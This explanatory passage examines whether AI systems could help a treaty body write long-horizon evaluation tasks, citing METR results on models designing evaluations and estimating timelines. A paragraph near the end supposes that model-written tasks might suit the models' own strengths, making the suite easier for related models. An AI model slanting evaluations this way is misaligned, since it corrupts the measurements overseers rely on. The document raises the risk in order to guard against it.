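If AI systems could write good test tasks, the body could replace old tasks much faster. Li and colleagues have automated part of the job by turning working scientific programs into tasks where the goal is to rebuild the program, but they did not time any people on these tasks.

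METR's November 2026 update tested a harder task. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Secondhand accounts of the result differ slightly. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

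These statements could both be true if METR's bar marked a competent attempt and "useful" meant something METR would run, or if Opus 5.5 came so close to the bar that one writer counted it as a pass and another as a failure. Either way, models have improved a good deal in a year, but a treaty body couldn't yet leave the design of its task suite to them.

Writing another task of a familiar kind is also less work than designing an evaluation. The body would already have decided what to measure, so it could use AI for the parts that are easiest to check, such as setting up files, writing hidden tests and looking for ways to cheat the scorer. People would still choose the projects and confirm that each one requires a month of connected work.

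Using AI to write the tasks creates a conflict of interest. The model has seen the tasks it writes, and so has any company whose servers it runs on. The body could run a model with public weights on its own machines, which would keep the tasks away from the companies but would probably produce worse ones. Models may also write tasks that suit their own strengths, so the finished suite could be easier for related models than expected from the time humans take. Using reference models from several developers would help detect this.

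Even excellent AI task writers wouldn't remove the main delay, which is the time people need to do the tasks. If they cut the building stage from three months to one, a month-long suite would be ready in three months, before models are likely to solve tasks of that length. A year-long suite would still take 25 months, and models need only 17 to reach that length.
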